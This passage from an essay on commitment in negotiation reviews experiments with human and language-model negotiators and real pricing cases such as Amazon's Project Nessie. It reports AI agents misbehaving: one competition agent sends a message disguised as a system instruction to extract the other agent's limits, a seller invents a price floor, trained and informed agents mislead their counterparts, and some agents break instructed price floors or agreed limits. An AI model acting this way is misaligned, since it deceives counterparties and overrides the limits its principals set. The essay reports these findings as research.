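A machine can also make harsh offers without being committed to any of them. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people, two language models from 2024 and a purpose-built "Bayesian" agent in the same game, in which groups of three traded coloured chips. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone, and each player had a private value between 10 cents and $1 for every other colour. Players took turns proposing trades, with nine proposals per game.

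The Bayesian agent starts with probabilities for what the chips might be worth to the others. It proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself, given the chance that someone will accept, and revises its probabilities after each answer. It tended to ask for more chips than it offered, and the other players often refused. Even so, groups of Bayesian agents achieved 74–80% of the greatest possible gains from trade. Groups of people and groups of GPT-4o agents achieved 54–69%, and groups of Gemini 1.5 Pro agents achieved 42–45%.

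The Bayesian agents played only against each other, so these results don't show that aggressive machines take money from people. The percentages are also totals for the whole group, including the players who received the harsh offers. A Bayesian agent accepts any trade that leaves it better off at that moment, however lopsided. People mostly proposed swapping about equal numbers of chips, and might well have turned down trades that the Bayesian agents accepted.

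The study also provides little evidence about commitment. When another player refuses, the Bayesian agent learns from the refusal and can try a different trade on a later turn, which a bound agent can't do. The Bayesian agent's success shows only that a negotiator can do well despite frequent refusals if it gets more chances.

### What people think a machine may do

Niszczota and Antoniou studied what people consider acceptable when a language model acts for someone. In two experiments, 2,658 people in Britain and the United States rated every split of a small sum in 10% steps. Participants earned a bonus for matching the most common rating, so their answers reflect what they thought others would consider appropriate.

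In the British experiment, one side decided the split and the other had no say. Participants rated an equal split the most appropriate whether a person or a model chose it. But they rated eight of the 11 splits less appropriate when a model chose them, including every split that gave the recipient half or less. The gap was largest, 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1, when the recipient got £4 out of £10.

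The American experiment used the ultimatum game. Participants considered it no more appropriate to refuse a low offer from a model than from a person. But they considered it more appropriate to refuse a generous offer from a model than from a person, perhaps because such an offer is unfair to the person the model represents. They also did not object to a model refusing offers on someone's behalf.

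A seller who uses an AI that bargains hard may therefore meet more disapproval, but people may not think buyers are any more justified in walking away. These are opinions about what is proper, though, and people can behave differently. In Borthakur and colleagues' experiment, people refused low offers more often when they came from an AI.

### Wages, rent and procurement

All these experiments used small stakes. Fu and colleagues paid 40 yen a point, but for only one of the ten rounds, so refusing 40 points cost an average of 160 yen, or about a dollar. A worker who turns down a committed wage offer may lose months of income, and a tenant who refuses a rent increase may have to move, which should make them more likely to give in than someone in a laboratory. But they are also being asked to give up far more, which may make them angrier and more likely to refuse. The experiments can't show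 which effect is stronger.

Anonymity removes other reasons to resist. The students in Hilbe and colleagues' experiment sat behind partitions and used pseudonyms, so nobody could gain a reputation for standing firm. At work, an employee who refuses a poor offer may get a better one next year, and so may colleagues who hear about it. A landlord who takes too much from one tenant may find that the next one has been warned. Refusing is therefore more worthwhile in these settings than it was in the laboratory.

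Five hundred rounds is also far more experience than most people get. Someone who negotiates their pay once a year will never learn by trial and error that an employer's system won't change its offer, so they would have to hear about it and believe it. A purchasing manager who deals with the same supplier's agent every working day could reach 500 rounds in about two years.

A procurement employee is also spending the firm's money, so they personally lose less by holding out or giving in. Fu and colleagues describe a supply-chain experiment by Chen and Huang in which people acting as retailers bargained with language-model suppliers. The results were mostly similar to those between humans. But when the retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers, the models got higher wholesale prices. The models may have bargained better under those conditions,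 so the higher prices aren't evidence of commitment.

People may also concede to a machine because they trust its offers. Shen and Jin, whose work Fu and colleagues also review, found that people in hypothetical consumer negotiations adjusted their counteroffers less when bargaining with an algorithm, because they thought its offers were more accurate and better informed. The effect was stronger among people from lower socioeconomic backgrounds. A landlord who negotiates through software might benefit from this even if the software could lower the rent.

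Being able to leave probably matters more than any of this. Wang and colleagues conclude that people can't avoid extortion in such games unless they can leave, and their students could not. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016) found that extortion emerges readily once players differ in strategic power. A tenant in a city with few empty flats is in much the same position as Wang's students, while a manufacturer with five competing suppliers can buy from another one.

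## What have experiments with language-model negotiators shown?

Since 2025, researchers have run hundreds of thousands of negotiations between language-model agents. Hardly any of the agents could bind themselves to a demand, so most of the results are evidence about how well models haggle and how easily they concede.

### A week of trading at Anthropic

In December 2025, 69 employees in Anthropic's San Francisco office let AI agents buy and sell their belongings for a week. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude first interviewed each person about what they wanted to trade, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. Each person had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings and made offers on Slack. Once trading had started, the employees couldn't step in, and the agents couldn't ask them to approve a deal.

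Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, meaning that people actually exchanged the goods their agents had traded, such as snowboards and ping-pong balls. Agents in that market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

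For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price across the four markets was $12, so each difference is about a fifth of a typical price. People also completed about two more deals when Opus represented them. These estimates of the price differences could be somewhat too high, because Opus agents may have both bargained better and picked better opportunities.

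The people with the weaker model, Haiku, didn't notice their disadvantage. Participants rated the fairness of Haiku's deals 4.06 and Opus's 4.05, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a split that could easily be chance.

Some participants told their agents to bargain hard, including one who asked for lowball offers at first. Sellers who gave such instructions got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for asking prices, the difference fell to about $1 and was not statistically significant. Aggressive instructions had no significant effect on what buyers paid or on whether items sold. Participants chose their own instructions, so this was not a randomised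 test. The instructions also did not commit agents to a position, since an agent told to haggle hard can still settle.

The price gap between Opus and Haiku reflects skill rather than commitment. An Opus agent selling a broken folding bike asked for $75, received an offer of $55 and proposed $65, which the buyer accepted. A Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same person for $38. The Opus agent got the better price even though it made a concession. Commitment would also be expected to win better prices but lose some deals, whereas people with Opus got better prices and more deals. The people who did worse also didn't notice their disadvantage. Haggling skill can work unnoticed, but a commitment has no effect unless the other side notices it.

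The market met some of the conditions for commitment. Sellers had given their agents minimum prices, and the agents couldn't reach their owners to ask permission to accept less, much like Schelling's agent whose board has gone away. But the other agents couldn't verify those minimums. Each seller's minimum was also the same whichever model represented them, so the minimums can't explain why Opus did better.

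In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) used cases from an American business school's negotiation course and found that GPT-5, released in 2025, matched or outperformed students who had just taken the course. They narrowed 326 models to 13, partly by testing whether a model would reliably walk away when no deal could benefit both sides, which is the least a committed agent must be able to do.

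### Warm agents and high opening prices

Ruthless agents did badly in the negotiation competition that Vaccaro and colleagues organised. Their 2025 paper covered about 120,000 negotiations, and the 2026 version in *PNAS* covers more than 180,000, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). One entrant told an agent named "The Art of the Deal" to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. Other agents often walked away, and it lost so many deals that it struggled to claim value. Another agent, "Therapist 2.0", had instructions to build rapport first and then use whatever it learned to get as much as possible. It reached deals and claimed value in them.

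In their 2025 paper, Vaccaro and colleagues found that warm agents got less out of each deal but avoided enough impasses to gain more overall in two negotiations, over a lease and a job offer, where the two sides could trade one issue against another. They report no such advantage in the third, the sale of a chair, where price was the only issue. All these agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

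The overall winner of the competition prepared for each negotiation by working through its aims and its walk-away point. It reached a deal 81% of the time, among the highest rates of any agent, and claimed more value than 93% of its rivals. The agent that claimed the most value sent a message disguised as a system instruction, asking the other agent to list its offers from opening to "best and final" and promising that nobody would see the answer. Knowing the other side's limit would make a binding demand most profitable, but this agent used the answers only to haggle.

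In the benchmark of 15,000 negotiations from April 2026, toughness seems to have helped instead. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* pitted five models from 2025 against each other and against copies of themselves, as buyers and as sellers, over 600 product listings. In 400 of these, a deal could benefit both sides. As a seller, OpenAI's o3 first asked for 3.04 times its cost on average, while the other four asked for about twice theirs. o3 took the largest share of the surplus and closed the most deals of any seller.

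| Model and role | Conceded per round | Share of surplus when a deal was reached | Deals reached | Share counting failures as zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 selling | 55% | 77.0% | 95.6% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro selling | 43% | 72.6% | 91.7% | 66.6% |
| o3 buying | 47% | 47.2% | 98.0% | 46.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash buying | 67% | 24.3% | 86.4% | 21.0% |

The second column shows the share of its remaining gain that a model gave up each round. A typical o3 seller with a cost of $100 would open at about $304, then give up 55% of the $204 above cost, lowering its price to about $192. No other model conceded faster as a seller, so o3, the most successful seller in the benchmark, behaved very differently from a seller bound to its price. Gemini 2.5 Pro conceded more slowly when selling and had the lowest deal rate of the five sellers.

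Firmness seems to work better for buyers. Among buyers, o3 conceded the least and did best, while Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded the most and did worst, both in its share and in deals reached. Even so, o3 gave up nearly half its remaining gain each round. With only five models, which differ in many other ways, it is hard to attribute the results to any one behavior.

The results of the competition and the benchmark conflict less than they seem to. Warmth is a matter of tone, so an agent can be friendly while asking for three times its cost. "Therapist 2.0" was meant to be both friendly and greedy. "The Art of the Deal" was hurt by other agents leaving the negotiation, which o3 avoided by quickly lowering its high opening price.

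The two studies also compared different things. Entrants in the competition all used the same model but wrote their own instructions, so the competition compared bargaining styles. The benchmark gave five models the same instructions, which already advised them to open aggressively, so it compared how well each model carried out much the same style. Instructions may have mattered less at Anthropic partly because the employees' instructions came from interviews lasting less than ten minutes, whereas entrants in the competition tested and refined their prompts over several rounds.

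The benchmark allows a rough comparison with a seller bound to a single price. For each item, buyers' limits were spread evenly over a range. Call the distance from the seller's cost to the highest possible limit 1, and suppose the seller binds itself to a price p above cost. A buyer whose limit is v above cost accepts if v is greater than p, and the seller then gets p/v of the surplus. Averaged over all the buyers with whom a deal is possible, and counting refusals as zero, the seller's share is

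−p ln p

This is largest when p is about 0.37, where the share is also about 0.37. o3 got 0.736 on the same measure. A bound seller would have done only half as well, even if every buyer had accepted any price below its own limit. The comparison slightly overstates o3's advantage, because some of its buyers bargained poorly. It also assumes that the seller can't tell what each buyer would pay.

### Why models give way

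Models often understand what the other side wants and then simply give it to them. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, copies of Qwen3-235B, a Chinese model from 2025, negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery date, warranty and interior. In some trials, one or both agents saw a ranked list of the other's priorities. These agents' written reasoning showed that they took in the list. Halfway through a negotiation, informed buyers scored above 0.7 out of 1 for identifying what mattered most to the seller.

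Sellers did worse when they knew more. The average seller scored 0.446 when neither side had the list and 0.402 when only the seller had it, on a scale where 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is ideal. The buyer's score rose from 0.650 to 0.719, and the share of negotiations that failed rose from 13% to 22%. Final prices differed by about $1,000 or less between negotiations where the seller gave up its preferred car model or interior and those where the buyer did.

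The researchers then made both agents state, before each offer, what they would give up and what they wanted in return. Individual offers became more orderly, but the deals were no more efficient, and fully informed pairs failed to agree 20% of the time, up from 13%. The final price depended far more on the first price anyone mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

An agent that concedes easily would probably concede to a seller committed to a high price. But it might concede just as readily to a seller who opened high and was still free to lower the price, in which case commitment would add nothing. Evidence that models concede easily is therefore weak evidence that commitment works against them. Commitment may even help a seller less against such an agent than against a stubborn one, which would concede only if it believed the seller couldn't.

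Miceli-Barone and colleagues came closer to measuring belief. In their grocery negotiations, the side that didn't know the other's limit took most of the surplus. The agents' models included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both from 2026. GPT-5.2 rated how honest and how credulous the agents were, on scales from 0 to 4 with 2 as neutral. Informed agents averaged between 1.01 and 1.26 for honesty, meaning they rarely told outright lies but often misled the other side or held things back. Uninformed agents averaged between 2.25 and 2.69 for credulity, so they were slightly too trusting.

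The uninformed agents got the larger share even though they were trusting. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the informed side's misleading claims weren't convincing enough to change the price, and that the uninformed side's high opening demand contained no claim for the other side to doubt. When neither side knew the other's limit, the OpenAI and Anthropic models became mildly sceptical, with average scores between 1.44 and 1.89.

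In one of those negotiations, a seller running on Claude Opus 4.7 made a false commitment by claiming a price floor about $1 above its true one, for an item worth only a few dollars. The buyer couldn't check the claim. Slightly credulous agents might also respond to a real floor, but the experiment had no real floors to compare with the invented ones.

Training can make a model much better at taking money from an untrained one. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, by rewarding it only for its own profit. A trained seller facing an untrained buyer raised the price by 35% or 47% of the surplus, depending on the training method. The 47% increase put the average price above the buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money on average. The trained seller was also less honest.

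The trained seller was a harder bargainer facing a weak one, and it was not bound by any commitment. Training one model to play both roles against itself was less successful. The resulting model closed fewer deals than the untrained one, and in the worst case the two sides together lost a further 14% of the possible gains.

Some models sometimes break their own limits. In the April benchmark, sellers were instructed never to accept less than their cost. When o3 was the buyer and no deal could benefit both sides, GPT-4.1 sellers still sold at a loss in 11.5% of negotiations, and Gemini 2.5 Flash sellers in 9.5%. A price floor that exists only in an agent's instructions may therefore be weaker than the agent's owner thinks, and a buyer who knows this has reason to keep pushing for a lower price.

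### A comparison with bargaining theory

Stronger models are better at refusing deals that would lose them money. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports 9,840 negotiations between supply-chain agents, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. When models bargained with copies of themselves, the three weakest accepted a loss-making contract in 19.2% of negotiations on average, while the three strongest (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max) never accepted one.

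Two agents, a supplier and a buyer, had to agree on how many units the buyer would order and what it would pay in total. The supplier could make each unit for $30, and the buyer could resell it for $60. Only the buyer knew whether demand would average 80 units or 40. The agents had up to ten rounds, and each knew both sides' "patience", the fraction of its value that a gain keeps after each round of delay. With a patience of 0.9, a dollar in the next round is worth 90 cents now.

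Liang and Xu compared the agents with an equilibrium in which each side does the best it can given its beliefs and updates those beliefs sensibly as offers come in. The agents took 2.98 rounds on average to agree, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. They still reached a deal 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible gains, before counting the cost of delay.

In theory, the more patient side should take most of the surplus, because waiting hurts it less. In the experiments, the more patient side did get more, but by much less than predicted. When the buyer's patience was 0.4 and the seller's was 0.9, the buyer should have received about 13% of the surplus but got 40%. With those values swapped, the buyer should have received about 91% but got 71%. Models apparently lean towards an even split even when they have information that the other side is in a stronger position. If they respond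 to commitments in the same way, a committed seller would get less than theory predicts.

The main factors that Liang and Xu varied explain only about 15% of the variation in the buyer's share, and announced patience accounts for 90% of that explained part. Part of the rest came from the choice of model. In negotiations between two OpenAI models, a GPT-5-mini buyer got 35% of the surplus against a GPT-5.2 seller. When the models swapped roles, the GPT-5.2 buyer got 52%.

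A more capable model isn't always a better bargainer, though. Qwen3-Max was Alibaba's best model in the study, but it kept only 27% of the surplus when it sold to the best OpenAI and Google models. A buyer therefore can't safely infer how firmly an agent will bargain from how capable it is.

In the part of the study closest to commitment, a firm gives its agent a patience different from its own. This resembles choosing a delegate who is less desperate for a deal. Liang and Xu used the firm's true patience to calculate what it would earn if both agents had been told that its patience was 0.9, 0.7 or 0.4. The other side's patience stayed at 0.9.

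With seven of the nine models, sellers whose true patience was 0.7 did best when their agent was set to 0.9. But for sellers whose true patience was 0.9, a lower setting did not help on average with any model. Buyers' results were less consistent. With five of the nine models, buyers whose true patience was 0.9 did better when their agent was less patient than they were, perhaps because it wasted less time haggling.

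Making an agent look tougher can therefore raise a seller's profit, at least when delay is fairly costly. However, the gain could come from either of two changes, because a higher setting altered both how the firm's own agent bargained and what the other agent knew about it. The other agent also received the number as a fact, whereas a real counterparty would have to decide whether to believe it. Finally, picking the best of three settings after seeing the results tends to overstate that setting's benefit.

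### Models that can bind themselves

A few experiments do let models make binding commitments, and nearly all of them study cooperation. An early example, now mainly of historical interest, is *FRP-38* from Flashbots, a research organisation that works on blockchain markets. It tested three models from 2023: Claude 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Agents could sign contracts from a fixed list before playing games such as the prisoner's dilemma. The contracts greatly increased cooperation in the simpler games, but the results were mixed in a harder game about harvesting apples. In that game, GPT-4 sometimes proposed or accepted limits on picking nearby apples while it had plenty around it, then picked them and incurred the penalty.

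*CoopEval* (2026) tests other ways to sustain cooperation between newer models. In one, players can delegate their decision to a mediator, which acts for them in a way that depends on who else has delegated. Players who delegate give up their freedom to choose, but the mechanism is meant to help them avoid an outcome that is bad for everyone.

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, from July 2026, reports the most detailed of these experiments. Two copies of the same model each try to cross a board of red and blue squares. One starts with red chips and the other with blue, and each also has two green chips. Entering a square uses up a chip of its colour. A player who reaches the goal earns 20 points plus 5 for every chip left over, and a player who doesn't gets nothing. The six models tested included GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, both from 2025.

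Without contracts, players could promise to pay for each other's moves and then refuse. They broke 32% of these promises on average, ranging from 1% for Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3-30B. A contract that automatically transferred the chips raised the players' combined score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. Contracts in ordinary language worked less well. When each player needed the other's help, both reached the goal in 79% of games with automatic contracts, 61% with no contract and 46% with ordinary-language contracts. Models with ordinary-language contracts often declined further trades because they thought the contract already covered those trades.

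On boards where one player could reach the goal alone and the other needed help, the automatic chip contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68% and made no significant difference to the stronger player's. This imbalance should have given the stronger player an opportunity to extract value, but about half of those contracts had each player cover the same number of squares.

Another kind of contract let players promise each other up to 20 points for reaching the goal. On the same boards, these contracts were much more lopsided, with 39% giving points to only one player. When the stronger player used take-it-or-leave-it language, it negotiated an average net gain of 7.4 points.

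That figure is the closest these experiments come to showing that a hard demand can be profitable, but the demand wasn't binding. The contract bound the players only after both had accepted it, and until then the stronger player could have settled for less. That player could also refuse a deal and still reach the goal without the other player. A strong outside option like this makes "take it or leave it" believable without any commitment. The experimenters also didn't control when the models used such language, and another model picked out the examples afterwards. The models may have used it mostly in games where they were going to do well anyway.

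None of these experiments compares an agent that has bound itself to a demand, in a way the other side can verify, with the same agent making the same demand while free to back down. They therefore can't separate the effect of being bound from the effects of skill, tone, patience or a good outside option. They also don't measure whether language models yield more often to a demand because they know it is binding, or whether any extra money gained would make up for the deals lost.

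## Has software taken money this way in real markets?

In real markets, outsiders can usually see a firm's prices but not the limits it has put on its own software. Several cases still look like extraction by commitment. Judging each one requires knowing whether anyone gave up the freedom to back down, who changed their behaviour as a result, and who paid.

### Project Nessie

In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, joined 17 states in suing Amazon. Part of the FTC's *Complaint* (2023) concerns a pricing tool that Amazon called Project Nessie.

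Amazon usually matched the lowest price it could find at other online stores. The FTC alleges that tests in the early 2010s showed many of these stores were also matching Amazon, including when it raised its price. In 2014, Amazon began using Nessie, software that estimated how likely the cheapest rival was to follow a price increase on a particular product. Amazon raised its price where the rival seemed likely to follow, and kept the higher price once the rival had done so.

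Rivals often took a while to follow Amazon's price increases, and until they did, Amazon was the more expensive shop. It decided the risk was worth taking if they followed at least 20% of the time. If that was the break-even rate, a successful increase must have earned about four times what a failed one cost. Amazon needed a much lower success rate than the committed car seller, who needs 56%, because it could lower its price again if rivals didn't follow.

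According to the FTC, Amazon calculated that Nessie added more than $1 billion to Amazon's profits from 2016 to 2018, including $334 million in 2018. In April 2018, customers paid almost $194 million for more than 8 million items whose prices Nessie had set. If April was a typical month, the extra profit was about $3.50 per item, on an average price of $24. Shoppers would have overpaid by more than that, because the profit figure already subtracts what Amazon lost by selling fewer units at the higher prices. It also leaves out whatever people overpaid at other shops.

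Amazon disputes this account. *Amazon collected $1 billion in extra profits using algorithm* (Hadero, 2023) reports a company spokesman's statement that Nessie was meant to stop price matching from driving prices unsustainably low. He said it ran for a few years on some products, didn't work as intended, and was "scrapped" several years ago. The FTC says Amazon only paused it, in 2019, and that a senior executive asked about turning it back on in January 2022. A tool that stops prices from spiralling down also raises them, so the two sides may disagree more about Amazon's purpose and what shoppers would otherwise have paid than about what the software did.

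Even on the FTC's account, Nessie wasn't a commitment. Amazon turned it on and off at least eight times between 2015 and 2019, pausing it for the holiday season and Prime Day, when more people were watching. In January 2017 it ran the tool on twice as many products as before the holidays, to make up for the pause. Rivals' software followed Amazon's prices because its owners had set it to, not because anyone believed Amazon couldn't lower them. If anyone was committed, it was the rivals, whose predictable matching let Amazon choose when to raise prices. Shoppers paid the higher price to Amazon and its rivals alike, so the rivals may have profited too. ITIF (2024), a think tank that criticised the court for letting the case proceed, describes the accusation as tacit coordination, which would make Nessie closer to collusion than to commitment.

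No court has yet decided whether the FTC is right. In September 2024 Judge John Chun let the Nessie claim go ahead despite Amazon's argument that it only set its own prices and that other firms responded without any coordination (US District Court for the Western District of Washington, *Sealed Order on Defendant’s Motion to Dismiss & Plaintiffs’ Motion to Bifurcate*, 2024). At that stage a judge has to treat the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true, so the ruling is little evidence of what happened. New Jersey and Pennsylvania permanently lost their state-law claims over Nessie in March 2025, according to the legal news service Law360.

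Chun is due to try the case in Seattle, without a jury, from 29 March 2027. Both sides filed their last answers before trial on 25 November, according to Rhodes (2026), *Price Fixing*. The trial could still be delayed. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* reports that in October Amazon and the FTC argued over whether delays to a related California trial should push this one back.

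### Price matching and fast repricing

Nessie was an exception to a broader policy that the FTC also challenges. Jeff Wilke, who ran Amazon's consumer business, described a "game theory approach" in which Amazon would "never move first" on price cuts but would match every change to the penny. A rival that cut its prices would therefore win few customers from Amazon.

Stacy Mitchell, whose institute campaigns against monopolies, recounts two of the FTC's examples in Washington Monthly. The online shop Jet.com launched in 2015, and its executives believed it could charge up to 10–15% less. Within three months it had given up on lower prices and was just matching Amazon's. In 2017 Walmart offered discounts on about a million products to customers who picked up their orders. Amazon matched the discounts, and Walmart discounted hundreds of thousands fewer products than it had planned.

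Amazon's matching rule looks more like a commitment than Nessie does, because rivals can learn a steady rule and adjust to it. As in the theory of coercive pricing, Amazon might have needed a commitment to avoid undercutting rivals, but not to match their price cuts. But if the FTC is right about Nessie, Amazon overrode the matching rule on thousands of products when it expected to profit, so the rule was not binding.

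Amazon's rules for independent sellers are more visible to the people they affect. The FTC alleges that, since 2015, Amazon has removed a seller's offer from the "Buy Box", where shoppers click to buy, if it finds the same item cheaper elsewhere. Nearly 98% of Amazon's sales go through this box. Sellers who depend on the box have a reason to raise their prices on other sites, and shoppers pay more there. According to Rhodes, the FTC and the states put the cost of Amazon's pricing rules at more than $11 billion a year. That figure is for this wider case, not for Nessie. Amazon says the rules are about customer trust.

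Here the sellers do know about the penalty and change their prices because of it. Whether Amazon needs to be committed depends on how much imposing the penalty costs it. If another seller's offer takes the empty place, Amazon loses little by removing the first one, so sellers would expect it to do so even without a binding rule.

The best evidence on speed comes from Brown and MacKay, who collected more than a year of hourly prices for seven allergy drugs at the five largest online retailers in that category, which they don't name. Washington Monthly reports that they applied their model to the data and found that pricing algorithms had raised average prices by 5%. The retailer with the most advanced software raised its prices and still gained market share, because its rivals raised theirs by more.

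The 5% is the difference between actual prices and the prices the model predicts without algorithms, because nobody could observe the same retailers selling the same drugs without them. The estimate therefore depends on the model being right about how retailers react to each other, and it covers only one small category. Hourly prices show how quickly a firm reacts, but not whether it could have changed the rule behind the reaction.

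Some independent sellers on Amazon use a cruder method. Their software raises prices sharply overnight, when few people are shopping, to test whether rivals will follow. The economist Leon Musolff found this pattern in data on thousands of products from 2019 and 2020. Prices jumped at night and then drifted down as sellers undercut each other again, and over time the cycle raised average prices by more than 11%. The practice was fairly rare then, but software vendors now advertise it under names such as "Yo-Yo Repricing Rule". The method doesn't depend on commitment, because a seller whose rivals don't follow can cut the price again in the morning after losing few sales.

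### Petrol stations in Germany

German petrol stations began to adopt pricing software widely in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues studied the effect in a 2020 working paper, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. They had no list of the stations using the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden shifts in a station's behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster reactions to rivals.

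Stations that adopted the software increased their margins by about 9% on average, but only if they had local competitors. In places with just two stations, margins didn't change when one adopted it and rose by 28% when both did. The increase began about a year after both had adopted it. The margin is only a small part of the pump price, so drivers' bills rose by a much smaller percentage.

This counts against the idea that one committed or faster station can push up its rival's price, because margins should then have risen when only one station adopted the software. Assad and colleagues think it more likely that the algorithms gradually learned not to compete, which would be a form of collusion. However, the researchers may have misidentified some adopters, and stations that chose the software may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their margins. The researchers tried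 to correct for this using decisions made at brands' headquarters, but the correction works only if those decisions affected local margins through the software alone.

### Trading ahead of someone else

On a decentralised exchange, people swap cryptocurrencies through programs that run on a blockchain. A user announces a trade publicly, and it goes through a little later. The price may move in between, so the user also states the worst rate they will accept.

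Suppose a user offers $1,000 for 100 tokens, quoted at $10 each, but will accept as few as 97. A trader's software detects the order, buys tokens first, and pushes the price up until the user's money buys only 97. It then sells its tokens at the higher price. The user gets three fewer tokens, a loss of about $30. This is called a sandwich attack because the trader's two transactions surround the user's. Part of the $30 goes to fees or to others in the market (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2024, *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments*), and the trader keeps the rest.

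The trader doesn't need to commit to anything. Only the user has committed in advance, by publishing a reservation price and sending an order that can't be adjusted to what happens next. The trader can therefore take nearly everything up to that price.

The miners who decide the order of transactions are especially well placed to do this, because they can simulate the results of other people's orders and insert their own trade just before or after. In 2023 Sun and colleagues put the incentives at stake in such systems at several million to billions of dollars. That range is too wide to give much idea of scale, and it describes what participants could gain, not a measured total of users' losses.

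### A proposed attack that does need commitment

Landis and Schwartzbach ask what would happen if miners could also make binding commitments that depend on what other miners do. In their model, a user wants one transaction carried out. Several miners take turns in a known order, and any of them could carry it out for a fee.

Suppose the transaction is worth $100 to the user now and loses 5% of its value with each turn of delay. Without commitments, the first miner can charge no more than $5, because the second would do the job for nothing a turn later and leave the user with $95. If delay didn't matter to the user, the fee would fall to zero.

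Now suppose the first miner commits to doing the job for free if any later miner asks for less than the full $100. Later miners then can't win the user's business by charging less, so they have no reason to try. Once they all ask for $100, the first miner can demand $100 too. It can also take the money as a direct payment, which avoids the waste of a sandwich attack.

The first miner would not want to carry out this threat. If the second miner asked for $50, the first could keep the user by charging about $52, so working for nothing would mean giving up that money. The threat works only if the other miners believe that the first has no choice. They then keep their prices high, and the user pays more.

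But both responses are fragile, because later miners earn nothing whether or not they go along with the scheme, and a user who pays $100 gains nothing from the trade. Landis and Schwartzbach suggest that the first miner could leave the user a small gain and reward miners who comply. Rewarding many miners would be expensive, but the first could promise a single reward to one of them, picked at random. The user in the model also has nowhere else to trade, while a real user would leave for an exchange that offered a better deal.

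The attack remains theoretical. Landis and Schwartzbach believed in 2024 that nobody could carry it out yet, partly because most blockchains can run only a limited set of instructions. They published it as a warning, because miners would have a strong incentive to use it if blockchains became capable enough.

### Software that bargains with suppliers

Walmart's automated supplier negotiations are the best-known case of a large company using software to bargain with smaller ones. The main published figures come from Walmart itself, in *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*, a 2022 *Harvard Business Review* article that Walmart managers wrote with academics.

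In a pilot with 89 suppliers, a chatbot made by Pactum reached agreement with 64% of them and saved Walmart an average of 1.5%. After Walmart extended the system to more countries, the chatbot reached agreement with 68% of the suppliers it approached and saved an average of 3%. These figures don't show what human buyers would have got from the same suppliers, or how much of the saving came at the suppliers' expense. A supplier that accepts a lower price in return for a longer contract may be no worse off.

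The article also reports that suppliers liked being able to make counteroffers, so the chatbot wasn't just repeating one demand. If it had fixed limits, they could have worked as a commitment only if suppliers knew about them. A supplier may also have conceded because it needed Walmart's business, as it might have with a human buyer.

Around a third of the suppliers didn't agree to a deal. If they carried on under their existing terms, each failed negotiation cost Walmart very little. A large buyer could therefore try a firm demand on thousands of small suppliers at low risk. But there is no sign in the published figures that Walmart did this.

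### Why it is hard to tell from outside

Of these cases, only the hypothetical one clearly depends on commitment.

| Case | Was the party that gained bound? | Who responded | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Nessie (alleged) | No, Amazon could switch it off | Rival shops' software | Shoppers |
| Amazon's price matching (alleged) | Unclear, but it made exceptions | Rival shops | Shoppers |
| Fast repricing of allergy drugs | Unknown | Slower retailers | Shoppers |
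| German petrol stations | No sign of it | Other stations with software | Drivers |
| Sandwich attacks | No | Nobody needed to | The user |
| Conditional commitment (theoretical) | Yes | Other miners and the user | The user |
| Walmart's chatbot | No sign of it | Suppliers | Suppliers, at least in part |

An outsider can't tell from price records whether a shop is bound to a pricing rule or freely chooses the prices the rule would set. The two kinds of shop would behave differently if the rule became expensive to follow, because only the unbound one could drop it. But an outsider who saw a shop keep following its rule then would still need to know whether the shop could have dropped it. That depends on who can edit the software, how long a change takes, and how often anyone has made one, and companies rarely publish these details.

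A hidden rule is probably not working as a commitment if shoppers are supposed to give way to it. But rival software can respond to prices alone, so Amazon could hide Nessie from shoppers and still influence what other shops charged.

Secrecy can also be a sign that a company has kept its options open while others thought it was following fixed rules. On 31 August 2026 the FTC and 22 states sued Amazon again, this time alleging that it secretly overcharged advertisers by more than $20 billion by manipulating how it set ad prices, according to Law360's *FTC, AGs Say Amazon Pocketed $20B With Fraudulent Auctions*. If that is true, advertisers believed in a commitment that didn't exist. Amazon (2026) denies the claim and says that its average price per click stayed flat after inflation from 2019 to 2024. It also argues that advertisers base their bids on results and not on descriptions of the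 auction, which would mean that few of them were relying on the rules.

Internal records could show whether a company was free to change its pricing rules, but they may be incomplete. The FTC accuses Amazon executives of using disappearing messages on the app Signal from June 2019 to at least early 2022, which covers the period when the company was allegedly thinking about reviving Nessie. Amazon calls the accusation baseless and told Hadero it had collected Signal conversations from employees' phones and let the agency inspect them.

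## What happens when the other side refuses or commits too?

Whether an agent profits from a commitment depends on how often counterparties give in, and they can choose to give in less often. They can also commit to firm demands of their own, which may make a deal impossible.

### Refusing just often enough

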